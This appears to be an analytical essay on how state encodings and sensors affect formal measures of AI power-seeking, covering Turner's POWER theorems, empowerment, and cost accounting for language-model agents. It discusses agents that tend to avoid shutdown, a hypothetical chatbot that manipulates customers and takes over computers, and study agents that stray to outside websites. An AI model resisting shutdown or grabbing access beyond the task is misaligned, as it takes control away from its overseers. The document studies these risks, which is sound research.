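In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they affect everything except a few conserved quantities. On an ideal billiard table, each collision multiplies an error in a ball's path by roughly the distance to the next collision divided by the ball's radius. If that ratio is 30, seven collisions multiply the error by 30⁷, or about 2 × 10¹⁰. An uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes two metres. Without friction, the total energy of the balls stays the same.

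Chaos mostly supports the argument, because although small details have large effects later, no agent can measure or control those details well enough to use them. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* makes this point about a gas of colliding balls, where even a superintelligence would track conserved quantities such as energy and treat everything else as random. The conclusion depends on limited precision, since Maxwell's demon could use details that other agents must ignore.

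Differences can grow without being chaotic. If 1,000 bacteria double every hour and the initial count is off by 1 per cent, the count after ten hours is off by more than 10,000 bacteria, but this is still 1 per cent, so the starting count remains a good guide to the later one. Minerals can behave similarly when a player invests them in more mining, so that an early lead lasts.

The argument would fail in a world that behaved like a cryptographic hash function. Changing a single bit of such a function's input changes about half the bits of its output, and nobody can predict which ones without running the function. If each minute of StarCraft replaced the state of the game with its hash, 100 minerals and 101 minerals would lead to unrelated futures. No summary much shorter than the full state would help predict those futures, and having more of something would not reliably be better. Wentworth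 replies that our universe is observably not like this, since people can predict a dog's behaviour without knowing where its molecules are.

Parts of our world do come close, though. The private key to a Bitcoin wallet is a 256-bit number, and a copy with one wrong bit does not open the wallet. This microscopic difference in a storage device affects what the owner can buy for as long as the record exists. A short description is still possible, but it has to be about access, such as "the owner has the correct key", and not about how similar two records are.

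### How far away is far away?

Someone still has to choose the time horizon. The churning of the Sun's plasma does not noticeably affect the motion of another star, but a solar flare can disrupt satellites around the Earth. Astronomers can predict orbits for centuries from the present positions, velocities and masses of the Sun and planets, but over many millions of years the orbits are chaotic. Schulman and Gaveau include this choice in their method as the number of steps t. They call their procedure objective once someone has chosen t, and accept that the cells, and therefore the entropy, change with it.

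This leaves less freedom than choosing any description at will. Someone who fixes the horizon, the possible actions and the outcomes of interest can't also decide that the colours red and blue will predict which marines the player can afford. But an agent rarely has just one horizon. A StarCraft player needs to know the tank's position to survive the next minute and the mineral count to plan the next twenty. Neither affects what the player can do in the next match.

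## Pac-Man and a sales chatbot: how the coding of states changes measured power

Alexander Turner's measure of power starts from an agent's states and actions, not from a list of resources or a summary of what lasts. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and calculates it for each state of a Markov decision process (MDP). A resource is then whatever moves the agent to states with more power. Turner notes that money does this for most people but would be of little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

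However, someone has to write the state encoding, and two encodings of the same situation can give different values for power. Turner and several of his readers have debated whether this makes the measure subjective.

### Power as average success

Suppose an agent is in state s and nobody knows its reward function R, so we draw R at random from a distribution D. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future: reward one step later counts γ times as much as reward now, and reward two steps later γ² times as much. Let V*(s, γ) be the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with reward function R collects from s onwards. Then

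POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over draws of R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

An agent in a final state, which it can never leave, collects R(s) at every step. Its discounted total is R(s)/(1 − γ), which the POWER formula reduces to R(s). If each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, every final state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent one step away from n final states can pick the best of n draws, so its POWER is the average of that best draw, n/(n + 1).

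In one of Turner's small graphs, an agent can go down or right. Going down leads to a final state. Going right leads to a junction, where the agent can either enter another final state or continue to a second junction that leads to two more final states. When γ is near 1, the rewards along the way hardly count, so the agent heads for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. POWER is 1/2 after going down and 3/4 after going right. Each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are reached by going right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

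When γ is near 0, only the next state matters. The lower final state and the first junction are equally likely to have the higher reward, so going right is optimal with probability 1/2. The horizon affects which position is worth having, as it did with the tank and the minerals.

Most agents may still leave a state where they have high POWER. Suppose the agent could also remain at the start for as long as it liked. Staying would keep every final state within reach, and the start would have a POWER of 5/6, but staying forever would be optimal for only one goal in five. Turner compares this to money, which people earn in order to spend.

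### What the theorems count

The main theorems don't assume uniform rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They then compare two actions by checking whether the options after the first contain a copy of the options after the second, meaning that swapping states in pairs could turn every option after the second action into an option after the first.

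If so, and the agent has no other route to the states involved, the first action tends to be optimal. Here "tends to" means that at least as many rearrangements strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. One version of the theorem holds at every discount rate but requires the copy to match step by step. Another, for agents that maximise long-run average reward, requires only that the endings match.

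In the small graph, swapping the lower final state with any final state on the right turns "end below" into "end on the right". The right side therefore contains a copy of the lower side, plus two more final states. Only the long-run version applies, because the agent needs an extra step to reach a final state on the right.

Suppose the reward is 1 at one of the four endings and 0 at the others. Going right is better in three of the four possible arrangements, and going down is better in one. If the reward is instead 1 at three endings and 0 at the fourth, going right is better in only one arrangement, and the two directions are equally good in the other three. "Most" in the theorem can therefore be a weaker claim than the 3/4 for uniform rewards suggests.

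Turner and colleagues apply the long-run version to shutdown. Models often represent shutdown as a single final state, and an agent that can reach other states and stay in them tends not to end up shut down.

### One ending or nine

Now suppose someone describes the lower ending in more detail, so that going down leads to a junction with k final states. If the agent can choose among them, there are 3 + k final states altogether, and going right is optimal with probability

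3/(3 + k).

The two directions are equally good when k is 3, and going down is best for most goals once k reaches 4. When k is a million, going right is best for about three goals in a million.

This calculation assumes that the agent does the choosing and that its goals can distinguish the results. The table compares four encodings of the lower ending, with γ near 1:

| How the lower ending is coded | POWER after going down | Probability that right is optimal |
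|---|---|---|
| One final state | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Nine final states, and the agent chooses | 9/10 | 0.25 |
| Nine final states, and chance picks one | 1/2 | 0.86 |
| Nine final states, and the agent chooses, but all have the same reward | 1/2 | 0.75 |

When chance picks among the nine states, the agent can expect only the average of their rewards, which is still 1/2, so the extra detail adds no POWER. Going right is optimal a little more often, because an average of nine draws is less likely to be very high than a single draw. When all nine states have the same reward, the agent's choice among them doesn't affect its reward, so POWER and how often going right is optimal are both the same as for one state.

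A finer description of this graph therefore raises POWER only where it adds choices whose results differ in value under the goals considered.

### Five googolplex game-over screens

Turner discusses splitting with an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man can move left into a ghost and die, or move right and survive. If he dies, the game stays on the game-over screen forever, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other endings. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules but drop its usual score, so that any screen can have any reward. Most reward functions then favour going right.

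The commenter ofer objected to this kind of argument, saying that the single bad ending might be a million different states that look alike to people, in which case most goals would favour it. Turner writes that he used to agree that his theorems depended on such subjective choices, but he changed his mind.

Turner replies that the people who build an agent settle the question, because they decide what it receives as input and what it can output. If the agent receives the game screen, and the next screen depends only on the present one and the action taken, then the screens are the states. Someone who says that the game-over screen is really 5 googolplex states (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) is making a false claim about the agent's input. Turner adds that if the claim were true, optimal agents would tend to die at once.

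Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, agreed that the interface determines the model but argued that choosing the interface is itself the subjective decision. One could code Pac-Man with only three states: the start, caught by the ghost, and "live happily ever after". Each direction would then lead to one ending, and going right would have no advantage. Turner answered that the theorems require no further choices once the architecture and the rules of the environment are given. He doesn't claim there is one correct architecture for every task.

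Turner is right that a critic can't change a finished system's POWER by imagining extra states, just as nobody can change the entropy in Myrvold's definition once someone has chosen the class of manipulations. Shimi's point matters more before the system exists, when a designer would most like to know whether it will seek power. Turner says the argument extends to agents that see only part of the world, but Shimi thinks the modeller has more freedom there.

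That freedom has limits. An agent with three states couldn't find its way around the maze, and one with a million codes for the same screen would have far more to learn for no benefit. Shimi expects that a range of encodings will be simple enough and perform well enough to be acceptable, and that these will mostly give similar measurements of power. Turner also finds it plausible that the choice makes little difference in practice, although neither proves it.

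### A blog that nobody reads

Another of ofer's examples adds a real object to the world. A student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. No two sequences of actions then lead to the same state, because each sequence produces a different blog. The graph becomes a tree that branches in the same way everywhere, and if the tree continues forever, every state has the same POWER.

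Suppose the agent in the small graph picks one of two actions at each of ten steps, and a log records its picks even after it has reached a final state. The log affects nothing else. Each first move leads to 2⁹ = 512 possible logs, so if rewards depend on the whole state, including the log, going right is optimal with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4 and no longer has an advantage.

Turner accepts this result and doesn't think it is a problem. If goals can depend on the log, it is easy to write a goal that rewards any given sequence of actions, so we shouldn't expect most goals to favour the same sequences. For the original goals, which ignore the log, going right is still optimal with probability 3/4.

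He also argues that the log is unlike ordinary records, because it continues after the agent's destruction. Once a robot is wrecked, its choices no longer affect a security camera's tape, so the usual reasons to avoid destruction apply again. Ofer replied that the robot could be intact but shut in a box with a recorder that still detects its choices. It would have no more influence on the rest of the world than a wrecked robot, yet the tree would branch as before.

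The boxed robot is a good counterexample to measuring power by counting distinct states alone, because that count gives the robot as much POWER inside the box as outside it. Ofer proposes giving simple goals more weight, so that a tiny part of the world such as a blog has little effect on what "most" goals favour. Turner agrees that the formula could use such a distribution, but he isn't sure it would have the effect ofer wants, because some simple goals do depend on the log.

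### What the chatbot can gain from a customer

Ofer's other example is a sales chatbot. Each episode is one conversation, and the state is all the text that the chatbot and the customer have written. The chatbot could keep writing after the customer has closed the browser window. If the state includes those messages, POWER is the same in every state.

Suppose the chatbot sends three messages and chooses between two versions of each. If the first message is rude, the customer closes the window. If it is polite, the customer reads the other two and decides whether to buy based on what they say. The customer's behaviour is predictable, and the final state lasts forever.

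| What the state records | Endings after a polite start | Endings after a rude start | Probability that politeness is strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message sent | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Only messages the customer read | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Only whether there was a sale | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The first and last rows have the same probability, but they differ on the other half of goals. Rudeness is strictly better for those goals if the state records every message, but it is never strictly better for any goal if the state records only the sale, because a polite chatbot can still end the conversation without a sale.

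The customer's attention is therefore a resource under the second and third encodings but not under the first, even though the customer, the chatbot and its possible messages are the same in all three. A shop would have little use for the first encoding, which treats unread messages as outcomes in their own right.

Ofer then argued that a very capable chatbot might write a message that manipulates the customer, takes over computers and prevents anyone from interfering. He imagined a state that records the position of every atom in a world like ours, with the chatbot's text appearing in it by magic. Turner replied that if nothing can stop the text from appearing, nothing in that world can give the chatbot more actions or take any away, so it has no power to gain.

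Ofer and Turner were arguing about different claims. Ofer was considering a particular goal, the amount the customer pays, which could well favour taking over computers. Turner was considering most reward functions over the model's states, across which no message has a general advantage. A real chatbot runs on a computer that someone can turn off. If the model includes that computer, some actions protect the chatbot's later options and others don't, and POWER would have to reflect this. Ofer pointed out that it isn't clear how to define the next state when the agent's computer is down.

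### Where the agent ends and its surroundings begin

All these encodings take for granted which part of the world is the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this choice, and the question of whether something is an agent at all, depends on a "reference frame". They start from a definition with four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition requires a prior choice:

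- The boundary can go in several places. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person who holds a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables a causal model includes.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
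- A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not if only a change of the rule counts.

The agent's boundary affects resources most directly. A stick is something the agent can possess or lose if it lies outside the boundary, but part of the agent's body if it lies inside. Abel and colleagues also cite work by Jiang showing that an agent's optimal policy can change with where the boundary is drawn, such as whether it includes the random number generator in the agent's software.

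Suppose the software's random number generator picks one of the nine final states below the junction. A modeller who counts the generator's output as the agent's action will calculate a POWER of 9/10, because an optimal agent would always pick the best state. A modeller who puts the generator outside the agent will get 1/2. The second model gives a better forecast, because a real generator's output doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

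Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong if one boundary predicts better than another. They also suggest that frames might be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power, though they leave open which principles are defensible. Their argument is purely philosophical, and they say the next steps are to define frames formally and give a proof. It extends the dispute about Pac-Man by suggesting that the engineers' diagram, which Turner could appeal to, may not be the only reasonable account of where the agent they built ends.

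### Which goals should count?

Thorstad uses state-splitting to argue against the theorems. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the agent's other options, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

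Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad answers. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the fact that shutdown is only one state gives us little reason to expect agents to avoid it.

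The second answer is more believable, and I don't think it defeats every version of the argument. Someone could still count only the differences that are likely to matter to an agent's goals and find that few of them remain after shutdown. But that requires evidence about the goals, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such evidence.

Thorstad's other objection concerns rearrangements of an agent's values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values can be arranged in 24 ways, and 18 of them make some crime the best choice, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. If we split blackmail into ten kinds, a crime would be the best choice in 12/13 of the arrangements, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

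Turner himself has made a related point. People reward agents for features such as eating dots or scoring touchdowns. Most rearrangements of such a reward function would follow no simple rule and would give very different rewards to nearly identical states, so people are unlikely to specify one.

Later theorems drop some of the original assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the results to non-optimal agents, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them to other goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They prove that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This set of goals is better motivated than the set of all possible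 rearrangements, but training rewards may do little to determine the agent's goals in states it has never encountered, and the encoding could matter again there.

In 2023, Turner added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." He thinks it is irrelevant because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. He has since suggested that the theorems may apply better to an agent's internal goals, defined over the concepts it uses to plan. If so, the relevant encoding is one that training produced, and we can't find it by looking up the agent's input format.

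### Money and computing power

None of these theorems identifies money or computing power as a resource. Turner and colleagues mention money when they introduce their idea of power, but only conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad points out that they offer little argument for the step from keeping options open to gaining resources.

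Suppose an agent with ten coins can either keep them all or spend one on bread. If the state records only the number of coins and whether there is bread, each choice leads to one ending, and buying is optimal with probability 1/2. If the state also records which coin was spent, there are ten endings with bread and one without, so buying is optimal with probability 10/11. The second encoding is accurate, but it counts the freedom to choose which coin to spend, which hardly any buyer would want.

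Computing power raises a different problem, because POWER assumes an optimal agent, whose planning a faster computer can't improve, as in the Bit Universe. A faster computer adds to POWER only if it makes new actions possible, for example because the agent can rent it out.

Tarsney's suggestion about money, energy and compute comes closer to the usual list of resources, although he calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" than the one he draws for survival or information. He also uses his example of the veto and the boost to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will tend to choose if we know almost nothing about their goals. Even when one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another plus an extra option, an agent with random goals may be no more likely to choose the larger set, because the extra option may never be the best one.

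Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving options, but argues that disempowering people might remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for something to "promote" a goal, and claims that Bostrom's argument needs an answer to this question.

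*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the formal results within limits. It says power-seeking has been proved or measured for optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, for learned goals under certain assumptions about training, and in small grid worlds. It leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss. Power here means keeping options available, so evidence that a system seeks power is not automatically evidence that it will want money or compute.

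Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about agents with a chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. He notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. The chatbot in the small example can guarantee either a sale or no sale, so it has absolute power if those are the only outcomes, but not if the outcomes also include what the customer eats for dinner.

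## A corridor and a language-model agent: control measured through a chosen sensor

POWER measures how well an optimal agent could do from a state, whether or not the agent could later tell which result it had brought about. Empowerment counts only results that the agent's sensors can detect. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* as a common measure of what living creatures gain from the different things they seek, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Each of these gives the creature more options. Empowerment measures those options without a goal or a list of resources, but it requires a sensor.

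### Actions as messages

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns a sent signal into a received one, such as a telephone line, possibly with errors. Its capacity is the most information, on average, that the received signal can carry about the sent one when the sender uses the possible signals in the best proportions. For empowerment, the sent signal is the agent's action A, and the received signal is its later sensor reading S:

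empowerment = maximum of H(S) − H(S | A),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before one knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

If each action leads to exactly one reading, H(S | A) is zero, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can produce (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

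Sensor errors reduce empowerment. An agent with two actions and a two-valued sensor has 1 bit of empowerment if the sensor is always right, but only 0.53 bits if it is wrong one time in ten. If the agent's actions don't affect the readings, empowerment is zero, however much the readings vary.

### Five cells and two sensors

A robot stands in a corridor of five cells. At each step it can move left, stay or move right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. One sensor reads the robot's position. Another, which could be a pressure pad in cell 5, reads only whether the robot is in the last cell. Over one step, the robot's empowerment in bits is:

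| Starting cell | Position sensor | "Last cell or not" sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The robot can reach three positions from cell 3 (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits) but only two from cell 5. With the pressure pad, nothing the robot does in cell 3 changes the next reading, while in cell 5 it can produce either reading. Cell 3 therefore ranks higher with the position sensor and cell 5 ranks higher with the pressure pad, even though the corridor, the robot and its moves are the same in both columns.

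The robot's position determines the pad's reading, so control measured through the pad can never exceed control measured through position. The ranking of cells 3 and 5 reverses because the pad registers none of the robot's control in cell 3 and all of it in cell 5.

The two sensors rank the cells differently only over a short horizon. Over two steps, the position sensor gives 2.32 bits in cell 3 and 1.58 in cell 5, while the pad gives 1 bit in both. Over four steps, the robot can reach any cell from any other, so all five starting cells tie under either sensor.

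The table also assumes that the robot knows where it starts. With the position sensor, its empowerment then averages 1.35 bits over the five cells. If it is equally likely to be in any cell and doesn't know which, its empowerment is 0.4 bits, because different moves from different starting cells can lead to the same final position. Salge and colleagues give a general inequality showing that information about the starting state never lowers average empowerment. This is similar to the result for specifications, where knowing more cannot hurt.

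### Whose sensor?

Klyubin and colleagues answer that the sensor should be the agent's own. In one of their examples, turning a page with the left hand is the same as turning it with the right if one looks only at which page is visible afterwards, but different if one also feels the hands move. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. This ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) makes the same point with a robot that can push a box but cannot sense where the box is.

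This answer fixes the level of description fairly well for an animal, since its eyes and ears already limit what it can distinguish. But whoever builds an artificial agent's sensors chooses the level of description for that agent. Under Turner's answer about Pac-Man, whoever builds the interface similarly makes that choice.

It also means that an agent can gain empowerment without being able to do anything new. Replacing the corridor robot's pressure pad with a position sensor raises the robot's empowerment in cell 3 from 0 to 1.58 bits, although it can reach the same places as before. Salge and colleagues deliberately combine control with knowledge of control, because an agent has to sense an effect to reproduce it, though one could object that this confuses the two.

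Klyubin and colleagues begin their introduction with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. A corkscrew could add one bit of empowerment for an agent with one bottle and a sensor for whether it is open, but it adds nothing if the agent lacks that sensor. A detectable effect need not be useful, though. Klyubin and colleagues note that an animal in a dark cave would gain empowerment from an organ that makes flashes its own eyes can see, whether or not the flashes help it in any other way.

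### From text to states

A language-model agent reads and writes text, so its sensor readings are much harder to count than cells in a corridor. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts distinct strings would treat them as two. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method designed to handle this problem.

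They estimate effective empowerment, which concerns the actions an agent actually takes, not the best possible mixture of actions:

effective empowerment = average of I(action; later state | present state).

Here I is the information the action carries about the later state, and the average is over the states the agent visits. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with smaller numbers more likely. A corridor robot that always moves right from cell 3 has no effective empowerment there, because its action never varies, although its channel capacity is still 1.58 bits. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, so an agent could take different actions from the same state.

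EELMA first uses a pretrained language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then trains on a matching task, in which it is given an observation and must pick out the text that actually came later from among texts from other runs. It does this both with and without the agent's action as an input. The average difference between the two matching scores is the estimate of the agent's influence, which is large when including the action makes the later text much easier to pick out.

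Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two games for which they could also calculate empowerment directly. In the first, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with boxes. The second was the Tower of Hanoi, with four disks on three rods and 81 possible arrangements. Across 800 runs, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct calculation was between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, an agent with an open route had more, and an agent that could push the boxes had the most.

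They then had a language model reword the observations. Direct counting, which treated each wording as a separate state, had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 on the Tower of Hanoi. EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13. One level of description is clearly better than the other here, because the rewording did not change what the agent could do.

### When more empowerment is not more ability

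Empowerment mostly rose and fell with performance. When agents did not write out step-by-step reasoning, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, and their rewards fell too. On WebArena, a set of realistic web tasks, the rank correlations between empowerment and reward were 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four kinds of site. The WebArena tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, which are all now well behind the best models.

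The failures are more informative about levels of description. On the simulated Reddit site, 40 per cent of Qwen's runs went to outside websites such as the real Reddit. This gave it control over a wide variety of pages and a high score, but it did not complete the tasks. In a simulated shop's customer service, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the varied error messages raised their empowerment above a larger model's.

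Suppose one model picks evenly among four invalid commands, each with its own error message, while another picks evenly between issuing a refund and arranging an exchange. If each distinct reply counts as a separate state, the first model has 2 bits of control and the second has 1. If all errors count as a single state, the first has 0 and the second still has 1. Grouping the errors gives the better measure, but recognizing this requires knowing what a customer-service agent is for. EELMA's encoder merges different wordings of the same message, but there is no reason to expect it to merge different messages that are equally useless.

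Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect when an agent gains access to something. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09 (true information is never negative, but the estimate can be). The difference was statistically significant for passwords alone but not for usernames alone.

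The agent got no reward for logging in, so the method identified the password as valuable only from what it made possible afterwards. This is close to the idea of a resource as something that widens what an agent can bring about. The method could help people monitor agents for access they should not have, but it would probably miss a password that the agent saved for use long after the run ended.

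### Gathering wood without being told to

Song and colleagues measured empowerment in agents that had other goals, while Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents to seek it. Their method learns a large set of "skills", or ways of behaving, and a classifier that uses the starting state and a later state to predict which skill the agent used. The easier the skills are to tell apart, the more control the agent has from that starting state. A second policy learns to move to states where many distinguishable skills are available.

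They tried this in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game in which players collect materials, make tools and fight enemies. With no reward from the game, the agent learned to gather wood and saplings, build a crafting table and make tools. It reached 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no outside reward. Early in training, it also built "houses" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. It learned to dodge and kill enemies because dying would end its control. An agent rewarded only for survival did not learn the more complex crafting.

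The choice of sensor partly explains this result, which is therefore weaker support than it seems for Omohundro's claim that agents with many different goals would acquire resources. The agent could see the whole game state available to it, a list of 1,345 numbers, but its empowerment was calculated from only 12 features of its inventory. Ji and colleagues chose these because they did not want an agent to gain empowerment from, say, a skill for lowering its own health. An agent whose score depends on what it can do to its inventory has an obvious reason to collect things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote down a list of resources, and Ji and colleagues chose a similar list as their sensor variables. The survival skills are more impressive, because health was not one of those variables.

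Another of their experiments shows the effect of the sensor more directly. A simulated four-legged "ant" shared an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables, including the ant's joints and position, the ant walked to the middle of the arena, where it could go in any direction. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball and kicked it in different directions. The ant had the same body and could see everything in both cases.

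Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, likewise give each agent an explicit sensor that selects what it seeks to control. When each of 125 simulated agents sought to control its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach flew together in one direction. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the sensor may not fully explain the different results.

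### A knob and a door

When states vary continuously, someone also has to choose the smallest difference that counts. Suppose a robot can set a knob anywhere along a one-millimetre track, or choose which of two rooms to enter. If its sensor distinguishes thousandths of a millimetre, the knob offers about 1,000 settings, or 10 bits, while the choice of room offers 1 bit. If the sensor can't detect differences smaller than a millimetre, the knob offers 0 bits.

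Ji and colleagues ran into this problem in training. Their classifier could learn to recognise tiny movements, so agents that barely moved got high scores. They added random noise to the classifier's input so that differences smaller than the noise no longer helped. The noise coarse-grains the input, but without a sharp cutoff between differences that count and differences that don't.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is general. In a world with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new goal if the goals are drawn without favouring any direction. The guarantee can fail when the likely goals concern some differences much more than others. In a continuous world, an agent can have unlimited empowerment and almost no ability to gain reward.

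### One run in four units

The same difficulty arises when people track what a language-model agent uses. They can count tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), money, processor time or energy.

*The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of agents that work against a running clock, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read 224,842 tokens and wrote 6,117 in an average run. The price was $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the run cost

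0.224842 × 2 + 0.006117 × 10 ≈ $0.51.

Tokens the model read made up 97 per cent of the total but 88 per cent of the cost. Another model in the study, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, used 36 per cent as many tokens per run and cost 62 per cent as much.

Going from tokens to processor time and energy requires guesswork, because companies publish little about how they run their models. *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's older GPT-4 needed about 0.000222 seconds of processor time per token, at a power of roughly one kilowatt. If these figures applied to every token in the GPT-6.1 Sol run, it would have taken

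230,959 × 0.000222 ≈ 51 seconds

of processor time, and about 51 kilojoules of energy.

Measurements suggest how uncertain this is. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the energy use of a whole computer, not just its graphics processors. A coding agent that had the machine to itself used 58.4 joules per token it wrote. When the system handled 16 requests a second, it used 0.92 joules per written token, partly because the processors worked on many requests together. At these rates, the 6,117 written tokens would take 357 or 5.6 kilojoules. These estimates differ by a factor of 63, and neither is based on the hardware that runs GPT-6.1 Sol.

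### What each account misses

The table takes a run at a fixed price per token, with a power meter on the computer that runs the model, and changes one thing at a time:

| Change | Tokens | Money | Processor time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider halves its prices | Same | Halves | Same | Same |
| The processor runs at half the power for 1.5 times as long | Same | Same | Up by a half | Down by a quarter |
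| The agent buys a one-line answer from another company for $5 | Almost the same | Up by $5 | Almost the same | Almost the same |
| The agent's final answer is wrong instead of right | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Measuring an agent's resource use in money leaves out work that nobody bills for. In *The World Won't Wait*, a small open model called Open-Jev-2B read 18 million tokens per run at a recorded cost of zero, because the figure covered only fees to outside providers. Together, the study's open models used 46 hours of GPU time.

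A token count treats all tokens alike, but *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) found that the tokens a coding agent writes account for most of the energy its graphics processors use. Removing tokens also does not always reduce the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38 per cent of the tokens in the output of an agent's tools raised the bill by 7 per cent, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

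Energy figures depend on where the meter is. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, the graphics processors used 55 to 59 per cent of the computer's power, so a meter on them alone would have missed over two fifths of it. *ProgRouter* (2026) gives its agents an energy budget of 4,800 joules and counts only what the graphics processor uses above its idle level. If the processor drew 50 watts when idle, the budget would leave out 3,000 joules in a one-minute run.

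None of the four accounts records whether the work succeeded. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore compares energy per token with energy per completed task, for models stored at different numerical precisions. Suppose a low-precision model uses 1 joule per token and a high-precision one uses 1.5. Each makes ten attempts of 1,000 tokens, and they complete 5 and 9 tasks respectively. The low-precision model uses less energy per token but more per completed task (2,000 joules, compared with about 1,670), so anyone choosing between them needs to know which figure matters before measuring.

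There is also no fixed rate for converting between tokens, seconds and joules, so none of them can serve as a common unit for all three.

### Control per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, combine the two halves of this subject in a measure called empowerment per joule. It is the highest ratio of information to expected energy cost that an agent can achieve through its choice of actions:

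maximum of I(actions; later reading) / expected energy.

Suppose every action of the corridor robot, including an active "stay", takes 2 joules, and the robot uses another 8 joules per step just by being switched on. In bits per joule, its control is:

| | Cell 3 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Position sensor, energy of the action only | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Position sensor, all energy | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Last-cell sensor, energy of the action only | 0 | 0.50 |
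| Last-cell sensor, all energy | 0 | 0.10 |

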